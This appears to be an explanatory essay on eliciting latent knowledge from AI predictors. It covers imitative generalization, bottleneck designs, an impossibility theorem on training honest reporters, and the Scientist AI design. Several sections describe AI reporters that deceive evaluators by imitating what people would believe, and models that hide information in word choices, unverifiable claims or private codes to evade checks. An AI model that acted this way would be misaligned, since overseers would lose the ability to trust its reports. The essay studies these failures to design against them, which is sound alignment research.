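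Demski's winning contest entry tests the connection more directly. Trainers change the predictor's state just enough to alter one answer, rerun the computation that follows, and check whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. In the plant example, they would remove the vapor from the predictor's state and check whether the theory's other claims changed to match. The counterexample is a reporter that monitors one small signal in the predictor. When the signal is disturbed, the reporter treats the disturbance as a code for an imaginary world and answers as a person would about that world.

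Other entrants rewarded answers that help a second AI, for instance by helping it guess the predictor's internal state, because random variation would be hard to use. But the reporter can then hide information in its choice of words. Restricting it to short answers and checking them for consistency prevents this, but the reporter can still encode information in claims that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A theory can hide much more information than short answers can. Three fitted constants with ten meaningless extra digits each can carry about 100 bits. Rounding would remove those digits, but the values of unobserved quantities could still be chosen to encode information. For example, C's figure for the waste could be −7 instead of −10, as long as the yield and the meter's error changed to match.

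## Requiring the written theory to produce the predictions

In the arrangements discussed so far, an opaque predictor makes the forecasts and the reporter's text has no effect on them. Several proposals make the forecasts depend on the text, so that a theory that predicts badly lowers the whole system's score.

### Imitative generalization

In imitative generalization, people make the predictions, and a computer searches for the text that most helps them predict well. Christiano called an earlier version "learning the prior", because ordinary training relies on a prior that nobody chose, and it may settle on a rule that no person would believe.

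Suppose every husky in a set of labeled photographs is standing on snow. The rule "white pixels in the lower half mean a husky" fits the labels as well as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", but fails on a husky standing on grass. Even people who have never heard of huskies find the second rule more plausible, because they know breed names describe dogs, not backgrounds.

The method looks for the text z with the highest value of

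log₂ Prior(z) + Σ log₂ P_H(y | x, z)

Prior(z) is the probability that people give to the text before seeing the data. The sum covers every case in the data, where x is what people see and y is what they have to predict. P_H(y | x, z) is the probability they give to the correct y if they take z for granted. The procedure has four steps:

1. People predict individual cases with the help of candidate texts, and a model learns to imitate their predictions.
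2. People judge how plausible the texts are, usually by comparing two at a time, and a second model learns to imitate those judgments.
3. A search uses both models to find the text with the highest total. People keep supplying new judgments as the search reaches new kinds of text.
4. People use the winning text to predict new cases, and a third model learns to imitate them so that it can do the rest.

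In the last step, the third model trains on a sample of the new cases it will have to handle, so only the people have to extend the old data to new conditions.

A simpler scheme would reward a predictor for accurate forecasts and penalize it if its explanations sounded suspicious. But its explanations could have nothing to do with how it made the forecasts. Imitative generalization avoids this problem because a text scores well only if people can use it to predict accurately.

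### Scoring the catalyst theories

For the yield meter, x describes the catalyst flow and the fan, and y is the meter's reading. The chemists' disbelief in a theory, −log₂ Prior(z), replaces the theory's length in the two-part code. Suppose they give theory A (the catalyst raises the yield) a probability of one half, or 1 bit of disbelief. They give each of the seven patches that turn A into C one chance in four, which adds 14 bits. They trust the meter, so they give theory B (vapor makes it read high) about one chance in a million, or 20 bits. Chemists at another plant have had trouble with vapor before and give B about one chance in a thousand, or 10 bits. These probabilities are invented, and the unexplained bits are the same as before.

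| Theory | Bits left unexplained | Total, chemists who trust the meter | Total, chemists who have seen vapor trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,600 | 9,601 | 9,601 |
| B | 3,500 | 3,520 | 3,510 |
| C | 3,500 | 3,515 | 3,515 |

Both groups reject A by about 6,000 bits, however much they like it. But the first group's search returns C and the second group's returns B, although both used the same records. What people accept affects the result again, because the prior now decides between theories that fit equally well. The preference for familiar explanations that rules out the snow rule for huskies also works against B at the first plant.

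One objection is that people are bad at assigning probabilities even to simple claims, which is partly why they need science. The reply is that no prior better than theirs is available. They can improve it with AI assistance, and if they came to trust a network's prior more than their own, they could adopt it.

The table also assumes that the chemists can use B properly. The second term of the formula measures how well people predict with a theory, and B requires them to calculate how vapor spreads through a building. If their mistakes left only 20 more bits unexplained across the whole record, C would win at both plants. Computers could do the calculation here, but a correct theory that people can't use would still score badly.

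### The knowledge bottleneck

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won one of the Alignment Research Center's prizes for a design in which the predictor has to work from the reporter's answers. One part of the system works out what is happening from the early footage and the planned actions. A second part has to predict the later footage, but can learn about the situation only by asking the reporter questions in ordinary language. Training scores the system on its predictions and, separately, the reporter on questions that people have answered.

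A human simulator passes on only what a person would conclude, so the predictions get worse whenever a person would miss something that matters. Suppose the plant's fan can stand in four places, each of which leaves a different amount of vapor around the meter and so changes the reading. A direct translator reports how much vapor there is, which determines the reading, while a simulator reports almost no vapor wherever the fan is. If the four readings are equally likely, the simulator's report leaves the predicting part with a loss of log₂ 4 = 2 bits per reading, or 2,000 bits over 1,000 readings. Training would then favor the translator if it includes enough cases that people don't understand.

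But the predicting part could also query the fan's location. A simulator would give the correct location, and the predicting part could then work out the vapor from it. In general, it can request the raw inputs and redo the analysis, so it needs honest answers only about those inputs. Krakovna and her co-authors suggest penalizing long answers, and questions and answers that don't resemble human ones. A penalty on length could also make the forecasts worse, although the loss might be small if a short summary contains what matters.

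A theory writer makes this problem worse, because predicting an experiment's result from a theory also requires knowing what the experiment is. The predictor therefore has to see the raw inputs, and if it is capable enough, it can learn about vapor from the records and ignore the theory. Developers would need a predictor that is too weak to do this but can still apply the theory.

*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) gives some evidence that a weak reader is enough. In these models, one language model writes a summary of what a student knows, and another uses the summary to predict the student's later answers. Pairing a strong writer with weaker readers gave accuracies 5–10% higher than using the strong model as the reader. Extracting the relevant information was evidently harder than using it, at least for students' answers.

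### Thinking via a human imitator

A related proposal, called thinking via a human imitator, makes the AI do part of its thinking inside a simulated human mind. The imitator gets a fraction of the steps the AI has before it must make a prediction. If the AI has 900 steps and the imitator gets a third of them, the AI thinks for 300 steps, and an encoder writes its results into the imitator's beliefs. The imitator then thinks for 300 steps, and a decoder carries the results back to the AI, which uses the last 300. Training can change everything except the imitator.

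The AI would predict less well if it wasted the imitator's share of the time, so the encoder has to supply beliefs that a human mind can reason with. When the prediction is finished, the encoder writes the AI's final state into the imitator once more, and a reporter answers questions using the imitator's beliefs. If the encoder translates faithfully, the reporter doesn't need to understand the AI.

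An encoder could translate faithfully while the AI is still thinking, then simulate a deceived person when it is time to report. The proposal prevents this by randomly varying p and the moment of the handoff, and by sometimes letting the imitator think further before anyone asks it a question. The encoder then cannot distinguish output that will be used for further thinking from output that will be used for reporting.

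A different counterexample defeats the design. The encoder could show the imitator what imaginary extra cameras would record, instead of translating what the AI knows. These pictures would be accurate and useful for prediction, and in training they would lead the imitator to the right answers. They would fail when a robber's trick would have fooled the imaginary cameras too. At the plant, the encoder could supply readings from ten imaginary meters, which would all be high because of the vapor. A chemist who saw the ten meters agree would believe theory A more strongly.

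After training, developers could set p to zero and let the AI do all the thinking, so the imitator wouldn't have to slow it down. The AI might still predict slightly worse if it had learned to think in ways that were easier to translate. The proposal's author thought it 90% likely that every simple design of this kind has counterexamples.

### Private codes in readable text

Each of these designs depends on the predictor interpreting words as people do. If training adjusts the writer and the predictor together, they can develop a private code. Suppose a 4,500-word report argues for theory A, which says that the catalyst works, and offers a choice between two equally natural words once every three words. Those 1,500 choices can carry 1,500 bits, which is enough to spell out theory B. A predictor that knows the code can then use B to forecast the measurements, while chemists who read the report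 see only the argument for A.

The chemists judge the plausibility of what they can read, so the coded report gets 1 bit of disbelief, like A, and leaves 3,500 bits unexplained, like B. Its total of 3,501 is lower than B's or C's at either plant. What produces the predictions is again different from what people read, but now both are in the text.

Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed removing information that doesn't affect an answer's meaning, which would defeat this code. At the plant, a separate program could reword every report before the predictor reads it. But rewording wouldn't remove a code that depends on what the report claims. The Alignment Research Center notes that when tampering is plausible, even the answer to whether it is happening can carry a message, because the observations don't determine that answer. Whether a report attributes the result to the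 meter or the catalyst could also signal something else.

The meaning of a word in a theory can also change. Christiano and colleagues warn that imitative generalization could keep a familiar concept in name only, which would be worse than losing the concept if people didn't notice. A theory could use "yield" to mean whatever the meter shows and predict every reading correctly. Rewording the text wouldn't reveal the change. Having people make the predictions protects better against codes in the wording, because they would have to learn the code too. But they could gradually adopt the new meaning of "yield" without realizing it.

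Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built natural language autoencoders, which pass information through a text bottleneck (Anthropic, 2026). One language model describes part of another model's internal state in words, and a third rebuilds the internal state from that description. Training rewards the first and third models for accurate reconstruction. *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can check directly what the internal state encodes, so the researchers count an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions read as plausible interpretations, although the reconstruction goal does not require this.

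That plausibility is weaker evidence against private codes than it seems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable when the writer and the reader started as copies of the model under study. The researchers therefore trained both on ordinary summaries written by Claude first, then penalized the writer for moving away from that style. The descriptions may read well because of these steps. An implausible description is also hard to interpret. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* considers a description of dogs produced from a baking recipe. The description is unlikely to be a true explanation of the computation, but the post does not call it false, because nobody can rule it out.

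The style penalty discourages codes without forbidding them. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the writer originally chose between two words with equal probability and now always picks the one the code requires, the divergence is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. The coded report would therefore incur a penalty of 1,500 bits. If that counted in full and the plain reports incurred no penalty, the coded report's total would rise to 5,001 and B or C would win again. If trainers gave the penalty a hundredth of its full weight, it would add only 15 bits, for a total of 3,516. That would still beat B at the plant that trusts its meter, but not C.

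Image classifiers with concept bottlenecks have a similar problem. These networks score a set of named concepts and then classify the image from the scores alone. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that passing on exact probabilities improves accuracy but lets other information leak through the scores. The paper instead uses one model to caption the images and trains a separate classifier on the captions. The captioning model is frozen, so training can't teach it to hide information in the captions. Freezing the model that writes theories would also prevent this, but that model then couldn't learn to translate what the predictor had discovered.

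### Gradient descent and human science

The text also has to contain the predictor's knowledge, and some knowledge is hard to put into words. It is easier to teach someone to recognize dog breeds with pictures than with a description, and a blind person would need an extremely long text to classify photographs pixel by pixel. For protein folding, it is unclear what kind of explanation would help. The text might have to be about as large as the network it replaces, and people would then need AI assistants to find and argue over the relevant parts.

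Alternatively, z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. People could then use a part that detects dogs' ears without knowing how it works. But someone could label the snow detector "husky" without changing the predictions on the original photographs, so people would have to judge whether the notes fit the network's structure. The problem of finding the right translation would then be in the notes instead of the report.

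Christiano and colleagues think even knowledge people could understand may take too much computation to reach, as their AlphaFold comparison suggested. They want a solution that takes only a little more computation than training the opaque predictor, because developers might otherwise build the opaque predictor anyway. Gradient descent makes millions of small changes that improve predictions, while scientists make changes they can understand and defend. If training a predictor took 100 units of computation and automated science needed 1,000 to learn the same things, people with only 105 units would understand much less than the predictor had learned.

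This is an argument that the gap could exist, with no measurements. Christiano and colleagues don't see how to show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but they allow that someone might. Imitative generalization might avoid the gap, but the picture of the world it finds may contain no familiar concepts.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. Discovering the rules might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years, but with the running code, people might work out in a few years which parts of it correspond to tables and people. The right match might be obvious once they found it. But the researchers can't yet say how to recognize the right match for every possible model. Until someone can, people with a perfect predictive theory still face the original problem, with the theory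 in place of the predictor. A comment on *Notes on learning the prior* likewise treats a solution to something like ELK as one of two remaining routes to safety, because it might let developers restrict a model to knowledge that people can interpret.

The difficulty probably varies between sciences. Christiano and colleagues think that a deep change in physics, such as an AI that reasons about vibrating strings, is an unusually favorable case, because science might work better than gradient descent there and the translation might be relatively easy to find. Biology seems closer to the case that worries them more, in which the regularities are tangled. A theory of one catalyst is easier than either, because it can add a new fact about vapor and leave the chemists' other concepts unchanged.

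### The cost in accuracy

Experiments with bottlenecks give an idea of how much accuracy developers might lose. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) reports a test in which a model judged sheep's pain from their faces. When the model had to base its decision on eight numbers representing facial features, it scored a kappa of 0.524, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. A model without that restriction scored 0.578, and one that offered no explanation scored 0.609. The differences are roughly one standard deviation, so the loss of accuracy is both modest and uncertain.

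The same experiment shows that a bottleneck can look more meaningful than it is. The eight numbers matched people's descriptions of the facial features 80.1% of the time. Always guessing the most common state would have done better, because one state accounted for 85.8–89.2% of the examples for each part of the face. A theory's terms need a similar check, since a system could be right about "vapor present" on most days simply because vapor is usually present.

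Other bottlenecks hurt performance less. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, predictions from the written summary usually came within 2% of direct predictions and often beat them, and allowing longer summaries narrowed the gap. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a system that answers questions about a language model using a limited set of concepts. With enough training, it matched a method that reads the model's entire internal state.

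These results suggest that the loss in accuracy is acceptable where human concepts suit the task, as they do for modeling what a student knows. They are little evidence about domains where a predictor's advantage comes from concepts that people lack, which is where ELK matters most. If an opaque predictor left 2,000 bits of the plant's readings unexplained and B left 3,500, a company that cared only about forecasts would have a reason to keep the opaque one.

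### Theories that predict the same readings

The table shows what the chemists could learn from the accuracy of a system that has to forecast from its report.

| What the report appears to say | What the predictor uses | Bits left unexplained | Do poor forecasts expose the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 9,600 | Yes |
| A | B, through a private code | 3,500 | No |
| C | C | 3,500 | No |
| B | B | 3,500 | There is no problem |

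The chemists could look for the private code by rewording the theory without changing its meaning and checking whether the forecasts change. They could also delete the claim about the catalyst. If the forecasts stay the same, the predictor isn't using that claim.

C would pass both tests if the predictor computes its forecasts from C, because C would then be an honest report of how the predictor works, even though the theory is false. Requiring the text to produce the predictions can make a report honest, but the choice between B and C still depends on the prior or on a new experiment.

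This arrangement also has the disadvantage that a system that has only ever predicted from C may contain no knowledge of the vapor. With a separate reporter, an opaque predictor that has learned about the vapor still has that knowledge in its internal state even if the report is dishonest, and a better method might find it later.

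## What the 2026 impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl and colleagues prove results about whole classes of training methods, whereas the objections so far have each been a counterexample to one design. Their main theorem is that training can't guarantee honesty, even if every reward is correct, when it rewards answers and has no other way to choose between equally successful systems. Most of the argument is in the definitions, and one premise determines which of the earlier proposals the theorem affects.

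### A diagram of the weather reporter

A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node. The ordinary nodes, called chance nodes, represent facts about the world. A decision node represents something the AI chooses, and a utility node represents the score it gets.

Friedl and colleagues' weather AI uses a station's reports to answer questions. In the diagram, the wind is a chance node with an arrow to the anemometer's reading. The reading and the question have arrows to the answer, which is the decision. The score has arrows from the answer and from whatever the trainers check the answer against, such as another station's reading. A policy gives the probability of each answer for each thing the AI might observe. An intervention changes how one variable behaves and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. For example, jamming the anemometer is an intervention that makes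 the reading "no wind" whatever the wind does.

Each case needs two diagrams, M* for the world as it is and Mᴬ for the world as the AI believes it to be. If the anemometer has jammed and the AI doesn't know, Mᴬ still has an arrow from the wind to the reading, but M* does not. Friedl and colleagues assume that both diagrams contain the same variables and that the AI is never wrong about what it observes directly, such as the text of the station's report.

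### When honest answers are also true

An answer to a question about a variable Y is truthful if it gives Y's actual value. It is honest if it gives the most probable value under Mᴬ, given what the AI has observed. An AI is truthful or honest only if all its answers are.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on his linesmen for offside calls. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When he repeats a wrong call, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes they have been bribed, so he overrules a correct call, and he is honest too. The first referee lacked information, while the second had it but had a bad model of the world.

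Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both kinds of mistake. The AI must be capable enough, and it must be in a position to guess Y correctly, which means that its observations leave only one possible value of Y in the true diagram. Its honest answers are then exactly the truthful ones.

The proof relies on an earlier theorem by two of the same authors. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which performs well under a large enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. It shows this by recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent has to guess "windy" or "calm" without seeing anything, and we want to know what probability q it gives to wind. We tell it that with probability p someone will force the wind to blow, and otherwise nothing will change. The chance of wind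 is then p + (1 − p)q. If the agent switches from "calm" to "windy" at p = 0.2, the chance of wind at that point must be one half, so q is 0.375. The 2024 proof uses many such switching points to recover the causal model's probabilities and arrows.

The recovered model is exact if the agent always chooses optimally. If it doesn't, the model may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall as long as that shortfall is small. The theorem also assumes, among other things, that the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the world that determines its score and that the utility function is known.

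Theorem 4.1 follows fairly directly. The true value of Y has probability 1 in M*, and Mᴬ approaches M* as the agent becomes more capable. At some point the agent therefore gives the true value more than a 50% chance, and its best guess is correct. How capable it has to be depends on how many causes Y has, because each can add to the error. If each adds at most one percentage point, the true value still gets at least 80% with 20 causes. With 60 causes it could get as little as 40%, so the agent's best guess may be wrong until the agent becomes more capable.

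Honesty is easy to reward if someone can check every answer. A referee who earns a point whenever a video review confirms his call does best by reporting what he thinks most likely. Economists have used the same principle to design sealed-bid auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But this works only because the auctioneer hands over the object. An AI that answers questions after training may get no reward for any particular answer, so training has to produce honesty that continues without one. People who consult a theory before anyone has tested it rely on that kind of honesty.

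### Agents that match their evaluator

An evaluator is whatever checks the answers in training, whether a person, a program or another AI. At best, it can reward answers that match its own best guess. An evaluation simulator is an agent that answers with the evaluator's best guess. Friedl and colleagues equate it with the human simulator but allow evaluators that aren't human. A model trained on citation counts to judge research ideas, like the one described earlier, would be such an evaluator.

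The paper's example is an AI that learns to predict whether code is correct from examples that a human engineer has labeled. Later, the AI has to judge adversarial code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" may give the same answers on all the training examples, but they give different answers on the adversarial code.

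An agent is robustly capable on a set of environments if its policy gets the best possible score in every one of them. Lemma 1 concerns two scoring rules, one intended and one unintended, that have the same best policies throughout training but very different ones in some other environment. If the training method may produce any robustly capable agent, it may produce one that follows the unintended rule. The proof describes an agent that understands the world perfectly and pursues the unintended rule everywhere. The method may produce this agent because it gets the best possible score in training, but the agent does badly by the intended rule where the best policies differ.

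Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it shows what an agent must know and takes the agent's goal as given. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how an agent will act in new environments from its past behavior alone. According to Friedl and colleagues, those bounds allow for some uncertainty about the goal, but only if the agent's goal stays statistically correlated with the intended one in the new environments.

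Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who, in training, make mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the engineer labels 10,000 pieces of code and always passes the 20 that contain a certain fault. An honest agent that recognizes the fault matches 9,980 labels, while an evaluation simulator matches all 10,000. An agent counts as robustly capable only if its score is perfect, so every robustly capable agent is dishonest. If the engineer had mislabeled 20 pieces at random, the agent could not have predicted which, and answering honestly would still have been its best policy.

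This result guarantees failure, but the guarantee is narrower than the definitions make it sound, because one dishonest answer is enough to make an agent count as dishonest. An agent that copied the engineer on the 20 faulty pieces and told the truth about everything else would also score 10,000, and the proof doesn't show that it would imitate the engineer on code outside the training set. A real network might also score only 9,980, since training rarely achieves the best possible score.

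In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator then have the same best policies in training but different ones outside it, as in Lemma 1. So training may produce the evaluation simulator, provided that training does not favor some robustly capable agents over others. This result generalizes the tie between the SmartVault's two reporters.

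### The premise of indifference

A training method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. The two need not be equally likely. The theorem would still apply if only one training run in a billion produced the evaluation simulator, and it gives no estimate of the actual frequency.

Friedl and colleagues give one example of a method that is not indifferent. It keeps training until an agent reaches some level of capability, so it never stops at a less capable one. A penalty on complexity or computation time can similarly distinguish between agents that have the same score. If training minimizes the total and one reporter has a lower total than the other, training can produce only that reporter.

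The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the penalties, but that alone doesn't show that they work. The table applies the theorem to the invented figures from the earlier sections, assuming that training finds the reporter with the lowest total.

| Training method | Is it indifferent? | Reporter it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers and nothing else | Yes | Possibly the human simulator |
| Complexity penalty; translator 30,000 bits, simulator 2,000 | No | The human simulator |
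| Time penalty of 1 bit per 1,000 steps, added to those lengths | No | The direct translator |
| Either penalty, with lengths and times unknown | Yes, for all the developers know | Possibly the human simulator |

In the second row, the penalty makes a possible failure certain. The last row is closest to real developers' position. For them, the penalty does not remove the premise until somebody can show which reporter it favors.

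The paper's abstract states the premise differently, as training that "depends only on agent behaviour". Ordinary gradient descent may fit this description but not the other. It receives feedback only on answers, but it may still find one kind of reporter more readily than another, as the optimists Christiano described in 2021 hoped it would. If researchers could show that it reliably finds translators, Theorem 5.2 would not apply, even though the feedback would still depend only on behavior.

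The other obvious way to drop the indifference premise is to base feedback on the model's internals. Developers who could read what the predictor believes about the diamond could reward answers that match the belief, so two agents with identical answers could score differently. Friedl and colleagues list this as empirical work they would like to see, so they don't think their theorem rules it out. But a tool that reads internals is also an evaluator. If the tool makes mistakes that the agent can predict, the reasoning behind Theorem 5.1 applies again, and the best policy is to match the tool's readings, including the wrong ones. Dropping the indifference premise doesn't prevent this, because Theorem 5.1 doesn't use it.

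One might attack the other premise, that the evaluator errs somewhere outside training. Further tests, such as weighing the product, reduce those errors, but the chemists would have to remove all of them to escape the theorem this way.

### Systems that only predict

Friedl and colleagues extend their results to non-agentic systems and name Scientist AI among them. The extension is natural because an agent in their formalism is only a rule that assigns a policy to each environment, and that policy can consist entirely of predictions. Richens and Everitt's conditions suit predictors better than robots, because they cover classification and regression, where an output doesn't change the thing being predicted, and exclude most tasks in which the score depends on how an action changes the world.

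The extension keeps the indifference premise, so the result doesn't show that Scientist AI would be dishonest. Whether the premise holds depends on how training selects between explanations that fit equally well. Bengio and colleagues, including Ward, acknowledge that their design does not fully resolve ELK.

### Theories as answers

Friedl and colleagues restrict their results to questions about the values of variables. They note that their formalism leaves out questions about causal structure, and they assume that the developers and the AI share a set of variables and a language that refers to them unambiguously. But a theory that vapor makes the yield meter read high is a claim about causal structure, and a new theory may need a variable that people don't have. The theorems therefore only partly cover written theories, and applying the results to them takes some additional argument.

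The theorem covers the closed questions that a theory answers, such as "Did the yield rise?", which asks for the value of a variable. If a theory writer produces C (the catalyst raises the yield, with patches) while the writer's own model gives the highest probability to an unchanged yield, the writer's answer is dishonest by the paper's definition.

Some questions about structure can be turned into questions about the value of a variable. For example, we could add a variable that is 1 if vapor from the catalyst affects the meter and 0 if it doesn't, then ask for its value. This only works if somebody has already thought of vapor, and people often want a system that writes theories to come up with explanations nobody has thought of.

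The definition of honesty also becomes ambiguous. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 40% to theory B (vapor) and 30% to each of two theories in which the catalyst works. The most probable theory is B, in which the yield stayed the same, but the most probable answer to "Did the yield rise?" is yes, at 60%. A system that honestly reports its most probable theory will then contradict its own honest answer about the yield. Reporting the probabilities would avoid the contradiction, but Friedl and colleagues deliberately define honesty for plain assertions.

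This conflict can't arise under the conditions of Theorem 4.1, because a sufficiently capable agent would assign nearly all the probability to the true value of every guessable variable. Those conditions are hard to meet in science. The plant's meter is noisy, so its readings usually fit more than one amount of vapor. The capability condition is also demanding, since the agent has to do well under interventions such as sealing off the vapor or forcing the fan to run. A predictor that did well under all such interventions would probably have had to learn something like B, which is some reason to think a robust predictor contains a causal theory to report. A predictor that has only learned to forecast normal operation could rely on C's patches.

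Even the robust predictor doesn't have to understand the whole plant. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only variables that influence the score. If the score depends on the meter, these include the vapor, the fan and the yield. The waste leaving the reactor is an effect of the yield and doesn't influence the reading, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the predictor to know anything about it. A theory could therefore make a claim about the waste that doesn't reflect any belief the predictor holds.

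Friedl and colleagues' negative results extend to theories more easily than Theorem 4.1 does. Lemma 1 puts no limit on what a decision can be, so a decision can be an entire written theory. The two scoring rules then become "write the true theory" and "write the theory that the referees believe". If these agree throughout training, the same argument applies. Friedl and colleagues assume shared concepts, which make honest reporting easier, and also give the evaluator a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic. The simulator remains possible even with these advantages, so a severe ontology mismatch is unlikely to remove it.

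Which of the two theorems about evaluators applies depends on how trainers score theories. If they train only on settled science and the accepted explanations are all correct, Theorem 5.2 applies, and a human simulator is possible. If they reward referees' ratings of new theories, Theorem 5.1 probably applies, because a capable theory writer can learn that chemists who trust their meter prefer A to B. A penalty can then prevent dishonesty only if it is strong enough to outweigh the resulting loss in rating.

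## The Scientist AI design and its answer to the problem

The impossibility theorem does not rule out a training method that favors honest systems over dishonest ones with the same score. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, and his colleagues argue that the Scientist AI's training would do this, because it rewards explaining what people write instead of imitating it. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montréal to build the system, which would first be used as a guardrail to block harmful actions by other AI systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also lists hypothesis generation as a planned use.

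So far the design is mostly a list of requirements. The paper contains no finished algorithm for preparing the data and reports no experiments.

### Sentences as variables

The Scientist AI has a variable for every statement that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030." "Hello!" doesn't qualify because it is neither, but a sentence recording that Yoshua said hello does. The Predictor is a neural network that takes a statement y and some context x and outputs a probability that y is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives 0.05 as a sample output for the Montreal statement.

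Training pushes the Predictor toward the probability that ideal Bayesian reasoning would give:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here D_n is a dataset of n records and P_0 is a prior over causal models, which are programs that compute each variable from its causes. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favors short programs. No computer could calculate P_n exactly, so the Predictor approximates it.

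In the ELK problem as Christiano and colleagues set it up, the predictor's variables have no names, so nobody knows which one represents the diamond. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that his design partly avoids this difficulty because every latent variable is named by a sentence. Anyone who can write the sentence can ask for its probability.

### Facts and records of claims

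Most of what people write is not reliably true, so before training, a step called contextualization puts each record in the data into one of two forms. Factual syntax is for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source made a statement at a particular time and place. For example, if the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is accelerating upward, the data will contain a true record that the website made this claim.

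In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues consider what would happen if the internet filled with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat this, while one trained on contextualized records would learn more about the people who make the claim.

The Predictor can also use factual syntax for hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed. "The catalyst raises the yield" can then appear either as something a chemist wrote or as a possible fact about the reactor. Users who want to know about the reactor ask in factual syntax. If they ask about the sentence as something a chemist would write, they get a forecast of what people would say, much as they would from an ordinary language model.

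It isn't always clear whether a record should count as a verified fact or a communication act. Bengio and colleagues treat published scientific theories as communication acts, so that the system doesn't have to accept the current consensus. But one of their examples of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, and LawZero's examples of factual statements include "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Neither is a single measurement, a program's output or a proof. Whoever builds the pipeline will have to decide which theories are well enough established to count as facts.

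### The Explainer

The Explainer, a second trained component, proposes latent statements that might account for whatever the Predictor has to predict. The Predictor, not the Explainer, assigns the probability that each statement is true, and the system averages its predictions over several small sets of proposed statements. It can then show users the statements along with the answer.

Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer a generator and the Predictor an estimator. They compare the pair to the untrusted prover and trusted verifier in the theory of proof systems, where a verifier can benefit from advice without trusting its source. On this view, misleading arguments that the Explainer sometimes proposes do no harm, provided that the Predictor evaluates them neutrally.

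Because of the averaging, a prediction might not rely on any single theory. Suppose the Explainer proposes ten sets of statements about the yield meter, and seven attribute the high readings to vapor while three attribute them to a higher yield. The prediction then depends on both explanations, and an honest report would include both with their weights.

### One claim in training

This example applies the design to the chemical plant, with invented numbers. A chemist who has looked at the meter writes in a monthly report, "The catalyst raises the yield."

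1. Contextualization stores the sentence as a communication act, with the chemist's name, the report and the date. It stores the meter's readings in factual syntax, as statements about what the meter showed.
2. Training asks the Predictor how probable the chemist's statement was, and the Explainer proposes latent statements to account for it. Requirement 4.6 in the paper obliges the Explainer to include the claim itself, "the catalyst raises the yield", in factual syntax. It can add others, such as "vapor from the catalyst makes the meter read high".
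3. The Predictor assigns a probability to each latent statement, and to the chemist's statement if those latent statements are true.
4. Training adjusts the Predictor so that these probabilities fit the data and one another.

Suppose the Predictor gives the catalyst's working a probability of 0.2 and the vapor explanation 0.8. The meter reads high in either case, and a chemist who sees only the meter would write the sentence with probability 0.9 in either case. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the catalyst works is then

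(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2

The report leaves the probability that the catalyst works at 0.2, and so would ten more from chemists who had looked at the same meter. But if someone who had weighed the product would write "the yield has not changed" with probability 0.1 when the catalyst works and 0.95 when it doesn't, her report would lower the probability to about 0.03. The calculation weights each report by how strongly it depends on what happened in the reactor, whereas a human simulator gives the majority opinion.

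Requirement 4.6 matters most in fields where the data consist almost entirely of claims. In those fields, training only on observed records would give the Predictor no practice in assigning probabilities to the facts behind the claims. Under the requirement, every claim provides some practice, because the Predictor must assign a probability that the claim is true. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system also needs some verified facts, mainly to learn the factual syntax. These can come from mathematics and computer programs, because the Predictor is supposed to carry the syntax over to other subjects.

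The requirement ensures only that the Explainer considers claims somebody has made. At the plant, it ensures that the Explainer considers theory A (the catalyst raises the yield), but not theory B (vapor makes the meter read high) if nobody has ever suggested it. The Explainer may well propose theory B anyway, since it is trained to propose relevant statements.

The example also depends on how the pipeline words a measurement. "The meter showed 110 kilograms per hour" is an observation, but operators at many plants would log it as "the yield was 110 kilograms per hour". If the pipeline copies the log into factual syntax, it records the conclusion of theory A as an observed fact, which training can't revise. Bengio expects a small percentage of errors in the verified facts to make little difference. That is plausible if the errors are scattered, but this one would recur wherever people trust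 their instruments.

### The reply to ELK

Bengio and colleagues discuss ELK directly, and first argue that the explanations have to contribute to the predictions. The Explainer must state which latent variables it relies on, the Predictor assigns their probabilities, and those probabilities go into the final answer. If an explanation looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities along the chain will be inconsistent, and the training objective penalizes that inconsistency.

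This should work against careless rationalizations. But it would not exclude theory C (the catalyst raises the yield, with patches), because its parts fit together. The choice between B and C therefore still depends on the prior.

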